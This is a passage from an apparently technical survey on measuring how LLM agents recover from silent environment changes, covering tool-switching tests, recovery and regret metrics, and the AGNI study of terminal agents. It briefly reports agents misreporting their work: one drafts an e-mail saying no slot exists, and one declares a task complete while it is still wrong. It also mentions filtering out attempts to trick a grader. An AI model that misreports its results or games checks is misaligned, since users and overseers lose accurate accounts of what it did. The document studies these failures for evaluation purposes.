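Ye's test of harnessed agents applies these distinctions to ordinary office tasks. In the main version, a simulated user repeatedly asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft an e-mail about it without sending it. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. The groups do the same job with the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. At any moment, one group works and every tool in the other two fails. A failed call indicates only that it failed.

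Each run has up to 90 turns, and a turn is one user request with however many tool calls the agent makes to answer it. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The run then splits into three copies with identical histories:

1. In the reversal, A works again.
2. In the novel shift, C works for the first time.
3. In the no-shift control, B carries on working.

After another 25 turns, the reversal and the novel shift each split again into three copies that run for 25 more turns. This yields nine endpoints, three after the first split and six after the second. Because the copies share a past, a difference between them should come from the shift rather than from the earlier conversation. Ye did 16 of these branching runs for each of four models: mimo-v2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5. All ran in the same open-source harness, Hermes Agent, with their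 full history in context.

The main measures are these:

- Target share, *s*, is the fraction of the agent's calls to the three groups that go to the working group, over the 25 turns after a boundary.
- Set-shifting accuracy, Φ, is the product of the target shares for all boundaries so far. An agent with a share of 0.5 after one boundary and 0.25 after the next has Φ = 0.125.
- Completion, *F*, is the fraction of turns on which the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, consults the supporting tools the request needs, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the e-mail. Extra calls to broken groups do not count against it.

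If the double caller were extended to three groups, with one call to each, its target share would be 1/3. Its Φ would be 1/9 at the first three endpoints and 1/27 at the other six, even though its completion would be 100%. Φ rises with commitment to the right group, so it has to be read alongside completion. Ye also recorded which groups the agent called on each turn, which helps explain a low share.

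### Three results

The table gives target share and completion after the first split.

| Model | No shift (B still works) | Reversal (A works again) | Novel shift (C works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.40, 100% | 0.82, 99% | 0.17, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86, 94% | 0.53, 75% | 0.40, 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70, 80% | 0.74, 74% | 0.23, 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 98% | 0.52, 100% | 0.25, 87% |

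After the novel shift, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, the best of the four, with a target share of only 0.25. On about half of the turns it called all three groups, so it reached C while still calling two groups that had stopped working. This resembles the double caller, but in the control, which had no shift, GPT-5.5 called all three groups on only 16% of turns. This counts as adaptation because GPT-5.5 widened its search in response to the failures, which protected most of its performance. It mostly failed to narrow the search again, and its target share rose only to 0.39 when C kept working for another 25 turns.

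Calling several groups may also reflect how an agent understands its tools. In two other settings, Ye described the same tools either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when they were described as complementary and about one when they were described as rivals. An agent that sees its tools as separate sources of information has a reason to consult them all, even if it has noticed that some are down. The scheduling test described its tools neutrally, so both readings remain possible.

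mimo-v2.5's target share was 0.82 when the reversal brought A back and only 0.40 when nothing changed. The return of A made the model's old habit correct again, so the 0.82 alone is not evidence of a quick and successful adjustment. mimo-v2.5 had never settled on B. Just before the split, only 41% of its calls went to B, and in only two of 16 runs did B receive at least 80% of them.

The habit explains only part of the figure. In the control, mimo-v2.5 gave B 40% of its calls, so A can have had at most 60%. After the reversal, A had 82%. The shift therefore moved at least 22 percentage points of its calls towards A, which is a real response but far smaller than 0.82 suggests at first. In the novel shift, where mimo-v2.5 had no old habit to fall back on, its completion dropped to 60%. In one such run, it went from three calls to eight on the turn when C took over, cycling through tools from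 A and B without trying C. It then drafted an e-mail saying that no slot was available.

Psychologists call it perseveration when a person who has learned a rule keeps applying it after it has stopped working. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs, and in those runs all its misdirected turns after the novel shift went back to B, which is perseveration in the classic sense. mimo-v2.5 had not settled on a rule in most of its runs, so its failures in those runs don't count as perseveration.

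Ye then added a prompt instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to a different group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups. Set-shifting accuracy, averaged over the nine endpoints, changed as follows.

| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

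GPT-5.5's improvement looks very large partly because Φ penalises extra calls heavily. The model was already completing most turns, and the instruction mainly stopped it from calling groups it did not need. For mimo-v2.5, the share of turns that missed the working group after a novel shift rose from 34% to 44%. The two models that benefited also score higher on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

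Telling agents more about the failure had much less effect than telling them what to do. In a small follow-up, failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the path tested went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's also barely changed. The word "temporarily" may have undermined the test, since it gives an agent a reason to retry the same tool later.

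### A script could pass

The instruction that raised GPT-5.5 to 0.86 is the switcher's rule in plain English. A few lines of code could follow it without a language model. Suppose a script starts with A, calls one group at a time, moves from A to B to C and back to A after each failure, and stops searching at the first success. When the working group changes from B to C, the script makes one failed call and 25 good ones over the next 25 turns, for a target share of 25/26, or 0.96. When it changes from B back to A, the script fails on both B and C before reaching A, so its share is 25/27, or 0.93. Multiplying these shares along each path and averaging over the nine endpoints gives a set-shifting accuracy of about 0.89, a little better than GPT-5.5 with the instruction. If the script also made the routine supporting calls, it would complete every turn.

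A high score on this test is therefore not evidence of self-revision. The script adapts, because its behaviour changes and its performance recovers, but it never examines an earlier decision or replaces its rule. GPT-5.5 may have done much the same when given the instruction, and its rule came from the experimenter. An agent that reached 0.86 without the instruction would be more interesting, but its score might still come from a habit learned in training. Rerunning the test without the agent's reflection step would help to show whether it did.

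A low score is ambiguous too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 while doing most of the work, and some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low-scoring runs used A from start to finish. In one of these, when C took over, the agent noted that every slot-finding tool it had tried had failed, took a time from a supporting tool instead, and drafted the e-mail. It did the same for the remaining 24 turns of that phase. The user got a draft each time, so someone judging the agent by its output might not have noticed anything wrong.

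The evidence is limited because the study has a single author, the tools are simulated, and the prompt experiment used eight runs per model. A repetition in a second harness found the same broad patterns in three of the models, but with only four runs each. The agent also faced no penalty for redundant calls, which would take time and money in a real office.

The most important limit is probably that the failures are deterministic. A tool in the working group always succeeds and a tool in a broken group always fails, so a single failed call proves that the agent is using the wrong group, and switching at once is close to ideal. If the working group also failed on 20% of calls, the script would make five calls to it on average and then two wasted calls to the broken groups. Its target share would be 5/7, or about 0.71, even with no shift, and its accuracy over two windows would be about 0.51.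 Ye suggests making reliability random in future work, so that no single outcome marks a shift. An agent would then have to weigh several results before deciding that its tool had broken.

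## How adaptation is measured

Suppose two reporting agents can each save a report to a folder or send it by e-mail. At first the folder works 90% of the time and e-mail 50%, so both agents always use the folder. Then, without notice, the folder's success rate falls to 10% and e-mail's rises to 90%. A tester follows both agents for ten more blocks of 20 reports each. In a control without the shift, success stays at 90%. The table gives success rates averaged over many runs.

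| Block after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Control | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Agent A sends a quarter of its reports by e-mail in the first block and all of them from the fifth block on. Agent B sends three quarters by e-mail from the start and never sends a larger share.

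### Drop, recovery, final level and cumulative loss

In these formulas, pₖ is the success rate in block *k* after the change, cₖ is the control's success rate in the same block, and N is the number of blocks.

| Measure | Question | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | How much does the change cost at first? | c₁ − p₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Time to recovery | How long until performance is back? | first *k* with pₖ ≥ cₖ | 5 blocks | never |
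| Final level | Where does performance settle? | p_N | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cumulative loss, 5 blocks | How much did the change cost in total? | Σ(cₖ − pₖ) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative loss, 10 blocks | The same, over a longer period | Σ(cₖ − pₖ) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The immediate drop depends on block length. If agent A had needed 15 reports to recover instead of 80, its whole recovery would have fallen within the first block, and the drop would have been based on an average of the failures and the successes that followed. Shorter blocks reduce this problem but make each score noisier.

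The drop, the time to recovery and the cumulative loss are measured against the control rather than the agent's own earlier score, because even without a shift an agent may get worse as the text of past tasks accumulates, or better with practice. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "adaptation" for any improvement to an agent or its tools after pretraining, so rising scores reported as adaptation in this sense do not necessarily involve a changed environment.

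Time to recovery depends on what counts as recovered. If the tester counts 75% of the control's level as recovery, the threshold is 0.675, and agent B passes it in the first block but agent A only in the fourth, which reverses their order. Noise can also make an agent seem to have recovered. Agent B, whose true success rate is 0.70, has about a 3.5% chance of 18 or more successes in a single block of 20 reports, so over ten blocks it would seem to have recovered at least once in about 30% of runs. Requiring two such blocks in a row cuts this to about 1%, but even an agent that has truly returned to 0.90 gets fewer than 18 successes in about a third of its blocks. The tester therefore needs to allow some tolerance below the control's level, and should set it before seeing the results.

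In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) describe a recovery metric that failed in practice. They evaluated systems from DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme, which aimed to build machines that learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Their Performance Recovery metric measured how much experience a system needed to regain its old level of performance after each drop, then fitted a line to these recovery times. A falling line was supposed to show that the system adapted faster as it gained experience. But some systems never regained their old level, so there was no recovery time to plot. Scores also varied so much that the evaluators often could not tell whether a system had recovered, and fitting a slope to uncertain recovery times compounded the error.

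Leaving out runs that never recover would make a system look better than it is. Reporting the share of runs that have recovered by each block is safer, because runs that never recover still count as not yet recovered.

The final level depends on when the test stops. After three blocks, agent A is at 0.60 and agent B is at 0.70, so a test that ended then would favour agent B, which ends up worse.

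Cumulative loss also depends on the horizon. One unit of loss is a full block of 20 reports, so agent A's total loss of 30 reports is 1.5 units. Agent B loses four reports (0.2 units) per block indefinitely, so it has lost less than A after seven blocks (1.4 units) and more after eight (1.6). If the company changes its systems every five blocks and the agents respond the same way each time, B is the better choice, and if it changes them every ten blocks, A is. The horizon should therefore match how long conditions last where the agent will work. If that is unknown, the tester can report when B's cumulative loss overtakes A's.

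### The adaptation gap and disclosure

Many tests give an agent a set of separate tasks in two versions, original and changed, and produce one success rate for each. Singh and colleagues define the absolute adaptation gap as

Δ_adapt = P_base − P_novel,

and the relative gap as this difference divided by P_base. Over the first five blocks, agent A averages 0.60 and agent B 0.70, so their absolute gaps are 0.30 and 0.20 and their relative gaps 33% and 22%. Over ten blocks, A's gap halves to 0.15 and B's stays at 0.20. The gap is the cumulative loss divided by the number of blocks, so it has the same dependence on the horizon. It also gives no information about the shape of the curve, and an agent that recovers slowly can have the same gap as one that recovers partially.

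The absolute gap can make weak agents look adaptable, because a low success rate can't fall far. An agent that falls from 0.20 to zero has the same absolute gap as agent B, although it can no longer do the task and its relative gap is 100%. The absolute gap can also make an agent look less adaptable when training raises both success rates. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments and from 7.1% to 11.1% in the changed ones. The absolute gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, while the relative gap stayed at about 80%. Since either gap can mislead, a tester should report the two success rates beside it.

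To find out whether an agent struggles to discover the change or to deal with it, the tester can run a third version of the task in which the instructions state what changed but not what to do about it. The disclosure gain is

Δ_disc = P_disc − P_novel,

and the recovery fraction is Δ_disc / Δ_adapt, the part of the gap that disclosure closes. Suppose that agent A, when told about the change, averages 0.84 over the first five blocks and agent B averages 0.72. Disclosure closes 80% of A's gap and 10% of B's. Agent A mostly needed the information, whereas agent B had some other difficulty, such as a habit of spreading its reports over both routes.

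This reading is limited because an agent that knows about the change from the start can plan around it and never has to abandon a strategy halfway. The gain therefore includes everything an uninformed agent loses by changing course, as well as what it loses by having to discover the change. It can be large even if that agent saw the error messages but failed to act on them. The recovery fraction is also unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.02, a chance difference of 0.03 between two runs gives a fraction of 150%. Despite its name, the recovery fraction does not measure the agent's recovery over time.

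### Detection delay, false alarms and perseveration

If the change happens at task τ and the agent first signals it at task *t*, the detection delay is *t* − τ. The false-alarm rate is the number of signals per task when nothing has changed, which a tester can measure in the no-shift control. A tester needs both figures, because an agent that signals a change after every task has no delay but a false-alarm rate of one per task.

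Suppose that each agent raises an alarm after *r* consecutive failures and that failures are independent. If each task fails with probability *q*, the average wait for an alarm is (1 − qʳ) / ((1 − q)qʳ) tasks. Before the change, *q* is 0.1. In the first block after it, *q* is 0.7 for agent A and 0.3 for agent B.

| Alarm after | Average time to a false alarm | Average wait, agent A | Average wait, agent B |
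|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in a row | 110 tasks | 3.5 tasks | 14 tasks |
| 3 failures in a row | 1,110 tasks | 6.4 tasks | 51 tasks |

The stricter rule makes false alarms ten times rarer but roughly doubles agent A's wait. Agent B waits much longer under either rule because it copes better, so it fails less often and has less evidence that anything has changed.

The measured delay in a language-model agent's response to a change depends on when timing starts and what counts as a response. If a folder changes in the morning and the agent first uses it in the afternoon, timing from the change itself makes the agent seem slow to notice something it had not yet encountered. Timing from the agent's first contact with the change avoids this. The agent may mention the change in its reasoning well before it acts differently, or without ever acting differently, so it is worth recording the first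 changed action as well.

A simple measure of perseveration is the share of attempts that use the old method after it has started to fail. In the example, agent A's share is 37.5% over the first five blocks and 19% over ten, while agent B's is 25% over both periods. The measure assumes that the agent had settled on the old method and that repeating it was a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on how noisy the environment is. Even before the change, the folder failed one time in ten, so a retry after a single failure is sensible. Two failures in a row are 81 times as likely under the new conditions as under the old (0.9² against 0.1²). But if the chance of a change is only one in a thousand, bad luck is still the more likely explanation after two failures. The tester therefore has to state how many failures an agent may see before another attempt with the old method counts as an error.

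### Forward and backward transfer

An agent that masters the new conditions may become better or worse at others. L2M's evaluators needed measures for this that would work across very different systems, which, as *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022) describes, ranged from autonomous driving to strategy games and had lifetimes of different lengths. Their solution was to compare each task only with itself. If X and Y are two tasks, or two sets of conditions, and the system learns X first, then

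forward transfer (X to Y) = score on Y after learning X / score on Y before learning X

backward transfer (Y to X) = score on X after learning Y / score on X before learning Y

A value above 1 means learning one task helped with the other, and a value below 1 means it interfered. The evaluators measured these scores in separate blocks when the system could not learn.

Suppose the tester restores the original conditions after the tenth block and stops both agents from learning. Agent A now sends everything by e-mail, which again works half the time, so it scores 0.50. Agent B still uses the folder for a quarter of its reports and scores 0.60. Their backward transfer is 0.56 and 0.67, respectively. Agent A adapted more fully, so it has moved further from what used to work. Both figures may understate how well the agents would do in real use, where an agent could notice the failures and go back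 to the folder.

Ratios become unreliable when the earlier score is near zero. A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 gives a transfer of 5, while an equal rise of eight points from 0.50 to 0.58 gives 1.16. Because some systems scored close to zero before learning, Baker and colleagues added an alternative, the contrast (a − b)/(a + b), where *a* is the later score and *b* the earlier one. The contrast stays between −1 and 1 if scores cannot be negative, but any improvement from zero, even to 0.01, gives the maximum of 1.

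Forward transfer in this form measures a system's head start before it has any experience of the new task, so it misses systems that begin no better but learn faster. One L2M team, led by the University of Pennsylvania, compared two configurations of a system that classified household objects, one of which, Meta-KFO, was designed for fast learning. Meta-KFO's forward transfer was exactly 1.00, because nothing in it changed until it saw data from the new task, and the other configuration's was nearly the same. The team also measured sample efficiency, which compares the level a system reaches and the experience it needs with those of a system trained on that task alone. Meta-KFO scored 3.40 and the other configuration 1.61. Meta-KFO also forgot more, with a backward transfer of 0.91 against 0.99.

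Baker and colleagues found that comparison with such a single-task expert was their most robust measure. The equivalent in a shift test is a fresh agent that has worked only under the new conditions. If it scores 0.90 from the first block, agent A's early failures come from its experience with the folder, but if it also starts at 0.30, the new conditions are hard to learn.

### Cost

Recovering can take many model calls or tokens (the chunks of text by which companies usually bill for language models), a long time, or a lot of money. Suppose agent A makes 12 calls per report during its first five blocks and eight afterwards, while agent B makes eight throughout. Counting calls on failed reports, A makes 13.3 calls per delivered report over all ten blocks and B makes 11.4, though A delivers more reports. From the sixth block on, A makes only 8.9 calls per delivered report, so the comparison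 again depends on how long the new conditions last.

Making few calls does not by itself show that an agent adapted well, because an agent can also save calls by giving up. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the models that adapted better took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on a changed task than on the original, while those that adapted worse took less than one extra turn. A fair count also includes the calls an agent makes to reflect and update its memory, even between tasks. Baker and colleagues chose not to measure the amount of computation used and named the lack of a standard measure for it as a gap in their set.

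### Regret against a fixed or a changing best choice

Cumulative loss compares an agent's performance with performance in a control world where the change never happened. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. If e-mail had risen only to 0.60, even a perfect agent would have lost 0.30 per block against the control. Regret instead compares the agent's performance with that of a better policy in the same changed world, so its meaning depends on the policy chosen.

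The standard mathematical setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. Let μₜₖ be the average reward of option *k* at time *t*. The best fixed policy always picks the option with the highest total reward, max_k Σₜ μₜₖ. A policy that picks the best option at each time earns Σₜ max_k μₜₖ, a total that *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) calls the dynamic oracle.

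Suppose the test also covers ten blocks before the change, when both agents scored 0.90. Over 20 blocks, agent A earns 9.0 + 7.5 = 16.5 and agent B earns 9.0 + 7.0 = 16.0.

| Comparison policy | Its total | Regret of agent A | Regret of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice (always e-mail) | 14 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Best choice in each period | 18 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Both agents beat the best fixed choice, so their regret against it is negative, which could suggest that neither can improve. This comparison suits an environment that stays the same. After a shift, comparing the agents with the best choice at each step is more informative. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* also allows comparisons between these two, by limiting how often the comparison policy can switch. In the example, one switch is enough to earn the full reward of 18.

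The best policy for each period is a demanding standard, because it adjusts to every change the moment it happens. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how close an agent can get to it. They limit the total change in average rewards over T choices to a variation budget V_T, counting only the largest change in any option's average reward at each step. The single change in the example, the fall in the folder's success rate, adds 0.8 to this total. For a fixed number of options, the lowest worst-case regret that any agent can guarantee grows in proportion to V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives an average regret per choice proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the environment keeps changing at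 a steady rate, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will vanish, so a tester should not expect it to.

An agent can reach the best possible rate by limiting the influence of old evidence. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) show this for three methods: restarting at regular intervals, using only a recent window of results, and giving older results less weight.

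### Regret on another procedure's own history

Both comparisons above assume that rewards do not depend on the agent's earlier choices. Suppose the mail server blocks any sender who has sent too many reports. Agent A, which began with the folder, might never reach the limit, and its log would show e-mail working well. A comparison based on that log would overstate how often the policy "always e-mail" succeeds, because that policy would have triggered the block. To find out what another procedure would have earned, one has to run it from the beginning, so that its own actions affect its later rewards.

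Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, apply this idea, which earlier researchers called policy regret, to agents that reflect while their weights stay fixed. They define

R_T(A, 𝓜) = J_T(A) − inf over μ in 𝓜 of J_T(μ)

J_T is a procedure's expected total loss over T tasks when it runs on its own history. Each task's loss is between 0 and 1. 𝓜 is a set of rival procedures chosen in advance. Each rival is a complete procedure for when to write, test and use new strategies. It must stay within a fixed budget, with failed attempts counted, and it can't use a strategy merely because agent A discovered it.

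Their main theorem gives conditions under which the average excess loss, R_T/T, has an upper limit that shrinks to zero. In slightly simplified notation,

R_T ≤ W_T + T(δ_T + f_T) + κB_T + U_T

The terms have these meanings:

- W_T is the loss while the agent is still waiting for a useful strategy.
- δ_T is how much worse per task the agent's new strategy may be than the rival's.
- f_T limits the chance that every attempt to produce such a strategy fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least ρ, whatever has happened before, then f_T = (1 − ρ)ᵏ after *k* attempts.
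- κB_T covers differences between the agent as it really runs and the idealised agent in the proof.
- U_T collects the remaining costs, including the cost of learning which stored strategy to use.

The average excess loss vanishes if ρ stays above zero, κ stays fixed, the number of attempts grows without limit, δ_T shrinks to zero, and W_T, B_T and U_T all grow more slowly than T. A model that would never propose e-mail has ρ = 0, and further attempts don't help it. An agent that finds the right strategy but drops it from memory doesn't meet the condition either, because a success counts only if the agent keeps the strategy and can use it. The term κB_T requires a small deviation to have a limited effect on later tasks. Without that limit, the bound Li and colleagues can guarantee for a deviation of size ε at each step grows as T²ε, the same rate at which an imitator's mistakes can compound.

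They also construct a small agent that meets the conditions. Each task gives it a 0 or a 1 and asks for the same number back, but its two starting programs add 1 or 2. After each of the first *k* tasks, the agent makes one attempt to write a new program, which is correct half the time, and a perfect checker recognises a correct one. It then faces k² more tasks. One of these includes an extra step that spoils a correct answer with probability 1/4. The expected loss is

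k + k²/2ᵏ + ¼(1 − 1/2ᵏ).

For k = 10, the agent following the schedule fails about 10.3 of 110 tasks. For k = 100, it fails about 100 of 10,100, so the average failure rate falls from 9% to 1%. An agent that never reflects fails every task, while the rival that repairs its program before the first task fails none. The agent following the schedule resembles one whose old method has just stopped working, but the task never changes during its run, so the example does not show recovery from repeated shifts. The schedule also depends on knowing *k* in advance.

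Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. This gives good reason to trust that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, although people still had to compare the English statements with their formal versions. It does not show that any real agent satisfies the assumptions. The paper reports no experiments with language models and makes no claim about a deployed agent. Its appendix notes that a finite set of logs cannot prove a condition that must hold for every possible history. Ordinary record-keeping can also break the assumptions. For example, if an evaluator keeps only the test results of successful runs, the scores no longer represent how well a strategy works.

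A small regret also means little if the rivals are weak. The constructed example has just two rivals, and one of them never reflects. A tester can estimate regret against a short list of rivals by running each many times from the same initial state. Reusing one agent's log requires far fewer runs, but it gives the right answer only if the agent's actions do not affect later conditions.

### What a report should contain

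A report should give the learning curve first, because readers can use it to calculate the drop, the time to recovery and the loss at any horizon. It should also include the curves of individual runs. Agent A's average could rise smoothly even if every run switched abruptly from the folder to e-mail, as long as the runs switched at different times. The average would exactly match the one in the table if 25% of runs had switched by the first block, 44% by the second, 63% by the third, 81% by the fourth and all by the fifth. Likewise, agent B's steady 0.70 could mean that every run recovered partially, or that three quarters recovered completely and the rest not at all.

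This also affects how certain the results are. Twenty runs of agent B give 400 reports per block. If all 400 outcomes were independent, the 95% interval around 0.70 would be about ±0.05. If some runs recover completely and others never do, it is about ±0.15, because only the 20 runs are independent. Testers should therefore calculate intervals from the differences between runs.

In L2M, a team led by the research institute SRI added change detection to a system that played StarCraft. The system's score for retaining earlier tasks, where zero means no forgetting, improved from −5.68 to −0.53. Baker and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they give standard errors of 2.13 and 4.49. If the two sets of runs were independent, the difference is only about as large as its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

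The no-shift control needs as many runs as the shifted condition, because uncertainty in the control's results adds to the uncertainty in every difference between the two. Resource use should be reported for each block alongside the performance curve, since an average over all blocks can hide a burst of resource-intensive searching after the shift.

Finally, the tester should return the agent to the original conditions and report its success rate there alongside any transfer ratio. Running this check on a copy of the agent avoids altering the main run. The score measures what the agent would do without new evidence if the copy's memory is frozen, or how quickly it can find its old method again if the memory is active. Agent A would score 0.50 with frozen memory, and its score with active memory would depend on whether it still tries the folder at all.

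## Detecting, diagnosing and revising

To recover from a silent change, an agent usually has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has changed, and alter its strategy. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Soni and colleagues, 2023) calls these steps detecting, characterising and accommodating a novelty. Characterising matters because one symptom can have several causes. When the reporting agent can't save a file, it should choose another folder if the old one is read-only, make space if the disk is full, and wait if the network is down. *AI Autonomy* (2022) argues that an agent cannot know how to respond until it has characterised the change, and that the right response to some changes is to do nothing.

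A success rate doesn't show which step an agent failed at. Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to identify that step. Singh and colleagues broke assumptions that successful runs on computer tasks had relied on, and had a judge label how far each agent got. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a hidden rule to learn by experiment, then changed the rule without telling them.

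### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues tested agents that work in a terminal, a window in which a user types commands to a computer. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), turns an ordinary task into a changed one. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool only if at least one attempt passes the grader, a fixed script that checks the result.
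2. GPT-5.5 reads those attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions they rely on but the instructions do not guarantee, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a tool.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption. For each change that survives filtering, it builds a modified environment and writes an adapted solution. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same.
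4. The pipeline runs both solutions in the modified environment. The adapted one must pass and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts at the changed task, and at least one must pass.
6. GPT-5.5 then reviews these attempts. Every passing attempt must show an adaptation to the change, and none may try to trick the grader.

In one task, for example, the agent must start a server in the background and train a small model. In successful runs, the agent started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. The changed environment contains a script that intercepts `nohup` and blocks the launch, but the server still starts without `nohup`. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped `nohup` and passed. In another, it kept trying commands that contained `nohup` and failed.

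The final test sets contain 345 pairs of original and changed tasks: 140 in ET-eval, 118 in TB-Lite and 87 in TB-2. A change tests an agent only if its strategy relies on what changed, so Singh and colleagues checked whether assumptions taken from GPT-5.5's runs also mattered to other models. Depending on the model and task set, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on changed tasks used the affected component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

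### Results on three task sets

Seven models attempted each version of each task five times, all in the same harness. Their average success rates are below, with relative gaps calculated from those averages.

| Task set | Original | Changed | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-eval | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 points | 37% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 points | 41% |
| TB-2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 points | 29% |

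The absolute gap is largest on ET-eval, but the models lost the largest share of their successes on TB-Lite. The two measures differ more for individual models on TB-2.

| Model | Original | Changed | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 points | 10.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 points | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 points | 18.2% |
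| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 points | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 points | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 points | 58.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 points | 67.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the largest absolute gap of the seven models, twice that of GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-OSS-120B started at only 28.0% and lost more than half of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini kept over 60%. Skill at the original tasks is still an imperfect guide to adaptation. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%), so its gap was larger in both absolute and relative terms.

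The average gap partly reflects the test's design. GPT-5.5 was instructed to produce changes that would lower the success rate of a weaker or less careful agent, so the gaps do not estimate how often an ordinary software update would cause an agent to fail. The changes seem fairly realistic, but the evidence for this also comes from GPT-5.5, which rated 72% of them at least four out of five for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

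### Agents that notice but do not diagnose

On ET-eval, telling agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. A large gain does not show that uninformed agents failed to notice the change, so Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 read the ET-eval runs turn by turn and label the stages each agent reached. An agent has recognised a change if it treats the evidence as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identifies the new condition well enough to fix the problem, and revised its strategy if it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

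| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised the change about equally often. Grok-4.20's rate then fell by 32.9 points, and three quarters of that fall came between recognition and diagnosis. Its revision rate of 47.1% probably understates how often it tried something new, because an agent that tried three different fixes without success would not count as having revised.

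Some runs detected a problem but failed to diagnose it. In one task, an inherited setting made the archiving tool add a folder name to every file it stored. A GPT-5.4-mini run detected the wrong names, repeated the same command, and stopped without fixing them. In another task, the agent had to create one file for each of three software releases, but the changed input repeated its header line, so a simple script created a fourth file. A GPT-OSS-120B run attributed the extra file to a blank line without checking the input, tried to delete a file that did not exist, and declared the task complete with four files still there. GPT-5.5 runs also failed this way. In one, a new text encoding made every search of some log files return zero results. The run treated the zeros as suspicious and repeated the searches, but still reported zeros.

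Weaker models were also more likely to repeat a failed approach. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20 retried again on its next step 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so 9% of the time.

For every model, runs that revised after a diagnosis passed more often than runs that revised without one. The pass rate was 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without for GPT-5.5, and 64% and 20% for Grok-4.20. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, since an easy change is both easier to diagnose and easier to overcome. A full diagnosis is not always necessary. In one task, a stray character in the first line of a script prevented it from starting. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini flagged that line as a possible cause but never inspected the character. It launched the script a different way and passed all 15 checks.

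GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 also ran with different reasoning settings, which complicates the comparison between the models. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, so it could write out a long chain of reasoning before each action, while Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning switched off. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, whose success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and passed 74.2% of changed ET-eval tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 74.5%. The lack of reasoning therefore can't fully explain Grok-4.20's 35.5%.

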